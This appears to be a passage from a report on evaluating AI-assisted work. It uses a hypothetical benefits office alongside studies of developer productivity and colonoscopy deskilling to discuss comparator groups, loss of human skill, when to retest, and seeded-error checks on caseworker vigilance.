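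An older trial still shows how people behaved with a particular kind of help, and that behavior may change more slowly than the models do. In the health trial by Bean and colleagues, many participants left symptoms out of their first message. A newer model's questions may be better, but its testers should still check whether people give it the facts it needs. Researchers can also reuse the older trial's scenarios and scoring.

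The size of the AI's effect goes out of date much faster. The office's example shows that a better model doesn't guarantee a better result, so an old result can't be treated as a minimum even if models have improved since. The office can measure a new model's error rate overnight by running it on old claims, but it can't measure the new catch rate until caseworkers have used the model long enough to form habits.

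### When people won't work without the AI

Two trials of software developers by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, show how the people-alone comparator can become unreliable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

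That result describes the tools of early 2025. The mismatch between measured and perceived speed matters for longer, because it is a reason to time people instead of asking them how fast they worked.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably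 made refusals more common.

Suppose half of the office's claims have long files, which take 20 minutes without the AI and 10 with it. The other half take 10 minutes without it and 9 with it. The AI saves 37% of the time overall, but if caseworkers kept every long file out of the test, the measured saving would be only 10%.

In February 2026, METR was considering running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and having researchers choose the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would reduce bias from the selection of tasks, but more developers might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

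The benefits office can avoid part of the problem because it assigns the claims. But it can't make reluctant caseworkers try as hard without the AI, and if they don't, the AI will look more useful than it is. The office should test caseworkers alone before it introduces the AI, while working without it is still normal. That baseline will also become outdated as rules and staff change. The 2% ceiling has the advantage of needing no comparison group.

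### Whether people lose skill

A people-alone group may also do worse because its members have been using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

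| Colonoscopies | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

A trial run only in the later period would have found detection 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it. Detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than in the doctors' earlier work, although that difference may be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a weakened comparison group could explain part of the benefit that many randomised trials have found.

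The study can't establish that AI caused the fall in unaided detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The mix of patients also changed, though the fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani says the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

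A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the rate before AI.

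Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured unaided work after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect in Poland may therefore have been real but temporary. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial lasted more than three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill among the less experienced doctors.

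AI may even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. This seems right, and the evidence is weaker still for caseworkers, whom none of these studies tested.

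### Good results now, weaker staff later

Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, offers a theory of how a workflow that performs best today can leave people less able later. He describes the change as

X_{t+1} = F(X_t, I_t, ε_{t+1})

where X_t is the present state, including people's skills and their reliance on the AI, I_t is the way the work is arranged, and ε is chance. An office can change the arrangement overnight, but it can't restore a lost skill as quickly.

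Heydari distinguishes two reasons people may come to contribute less. They may lose a skill through lack of practice, which makes further delegation more attractive, and practice or retraining may then help. Or they may keep the skill but use it less because checking a reliable AI seldom finds anything, in which case stronger incentives to check may be enough. To tell the cases apart, he suggests randomly varying the incentives and also testing people's ability when they are motivated to do well. Together, the two colonoscopy studies fit the second explanation slightly better, since unaided detection fell while doctors were using AI but not after they had stopped, but the studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

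To choose between two arrangements, Heydari adds the immediate gain, Δ, to the discounted difference in future value, γL, and compares the sum with the cost of switching. Suppose the office now has caseworkers decide provisionally before they see the recommendation. Showing the recommendation immediately would prevent 40 wrongful denials this year, but the lost practice would cause 100 more later. If a future denial counts for 90% of a present one, the sum is 40 − 0.9 × 100, or −50, so the office should keep its present arrangement. In practice, the office would struggle to estimate how many later denials the lost practice would cause.

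Heydari cites an education experiment in which the type of AI access made such a difference. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did better while they had it, but once they lost it, they did worse than students who had never used it. A tutoring version of the same model largely avoided this loss.

He also warns against judging a workflow by its lead over people working alone. If the workflow's score falls from 90 to 85 while the unaided score falls from 80 to 70, the lead grows from 10 points to 15 even though both scores are worse. An unaided test also doesn't measure everything that matters for oversight. In one of his models, two groups of people are both right 68% of the time working alone but differ in how many of the AI's failures they can cover. The office should therefore test caseworkers both without the AI and with its actual errors.

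The framework rests on theory and simulation, so it doesn't show how quickly caseworkers would lose skill, or whether they would.

### When to test again

Ali and colleagues call for a new evaluation after any change to the system. The benefits office can't recruit 178 caseworkers every time the supplier edits a prompt, so it might set rules for deciding which changes could affect the AI's error rate and which could affect people's behaviour.

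| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New model, even one with fewer errors | Full test, after several weeks' use |
| Less time per claim, or no supervisor available | Full test |
| New eligibility rule | Full test on the claims it affects |
| New screen layout or style of explanation | Partial test with caseworkers, using seeded errors and correct recommendations |
| Many new caseworkers | Partial test of the new staff |
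| Edited prompt or new provider route | Rerun of old claims, then a partial test if recommendations or explanations change |
| More claimants with irregular incomes | Recalculation from group results, then a full test if the total nears the ceiling |
| New logo or corrected spelling | None |

The office can screen a new model with a partial test right after the change, but it should not rely on that test for the verdict, because caseworkers may not have changed their habits yet.

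The office can often calculate when to act on a change in caseload. With the error rates in its reporting record (1% for regular incomes and 10% for irregular ones), the overall rate reaches 2% when irregular incomes make up about 11% of eligible claims, so the office should retest well before then. The number of claims matters too. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while its error rate halves. Its harmful approvals rise by 50%, an increase that a limit on the error rate alone would not detect.

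Performance sometimes declines without any identifiable change, so the office also needs regular checks. It could seed 50 errors into each month's work, spread over many caseworkers, and intercept the decisions before they take effect. At ten minutes a claim, this takes just over eight hours of caseworkers' time. If the true catch rate is 80%, caseworkers should catch about 40 of the errors. The office could investigate whenever they catch 33 or fewer.

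| True catch rate | Chance of an investigation in a given month |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4% |
| 70% | 32% |
| 60% | 84% |
| 40% | Almost 100% |

These figures assume that catches are independent. The check would quickly reveal a collapse in vigilance, but if the catch rate fell to 70%, the chance of triggering an investigation within three months would be only about 68%. The office could detect smaller declines by pooling results from several months. It also has to draw the seeded errors from the current model, because caseworkers may still be good at catching mistakes that the AI no longer makes.

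With the new model and 20,000 eligible claims a year, 50 extra errors a month would raise the share of eligible claims with a wrong recommendation from 2% to almost 5%. The office would therefore have to treat the seeding as part of the tested workflow.

The office can also agree on some changes in advance. The FDA allows this for AI-enabled medical devices through a *predetermined change control plan*, which the manufacturer submits for review with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, the results each change must achieve, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

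A similar plan in the office's contract could let the supplier update the model within set limits. If those limits covered only the model's accuracy, the office would accept the 2% model without checking whether caseworkers still caught its errors. The plan should also require a trial period at one branch, a catch rate of at least 70% after several weeks' use, and continued access to the old model in case the new one fails.
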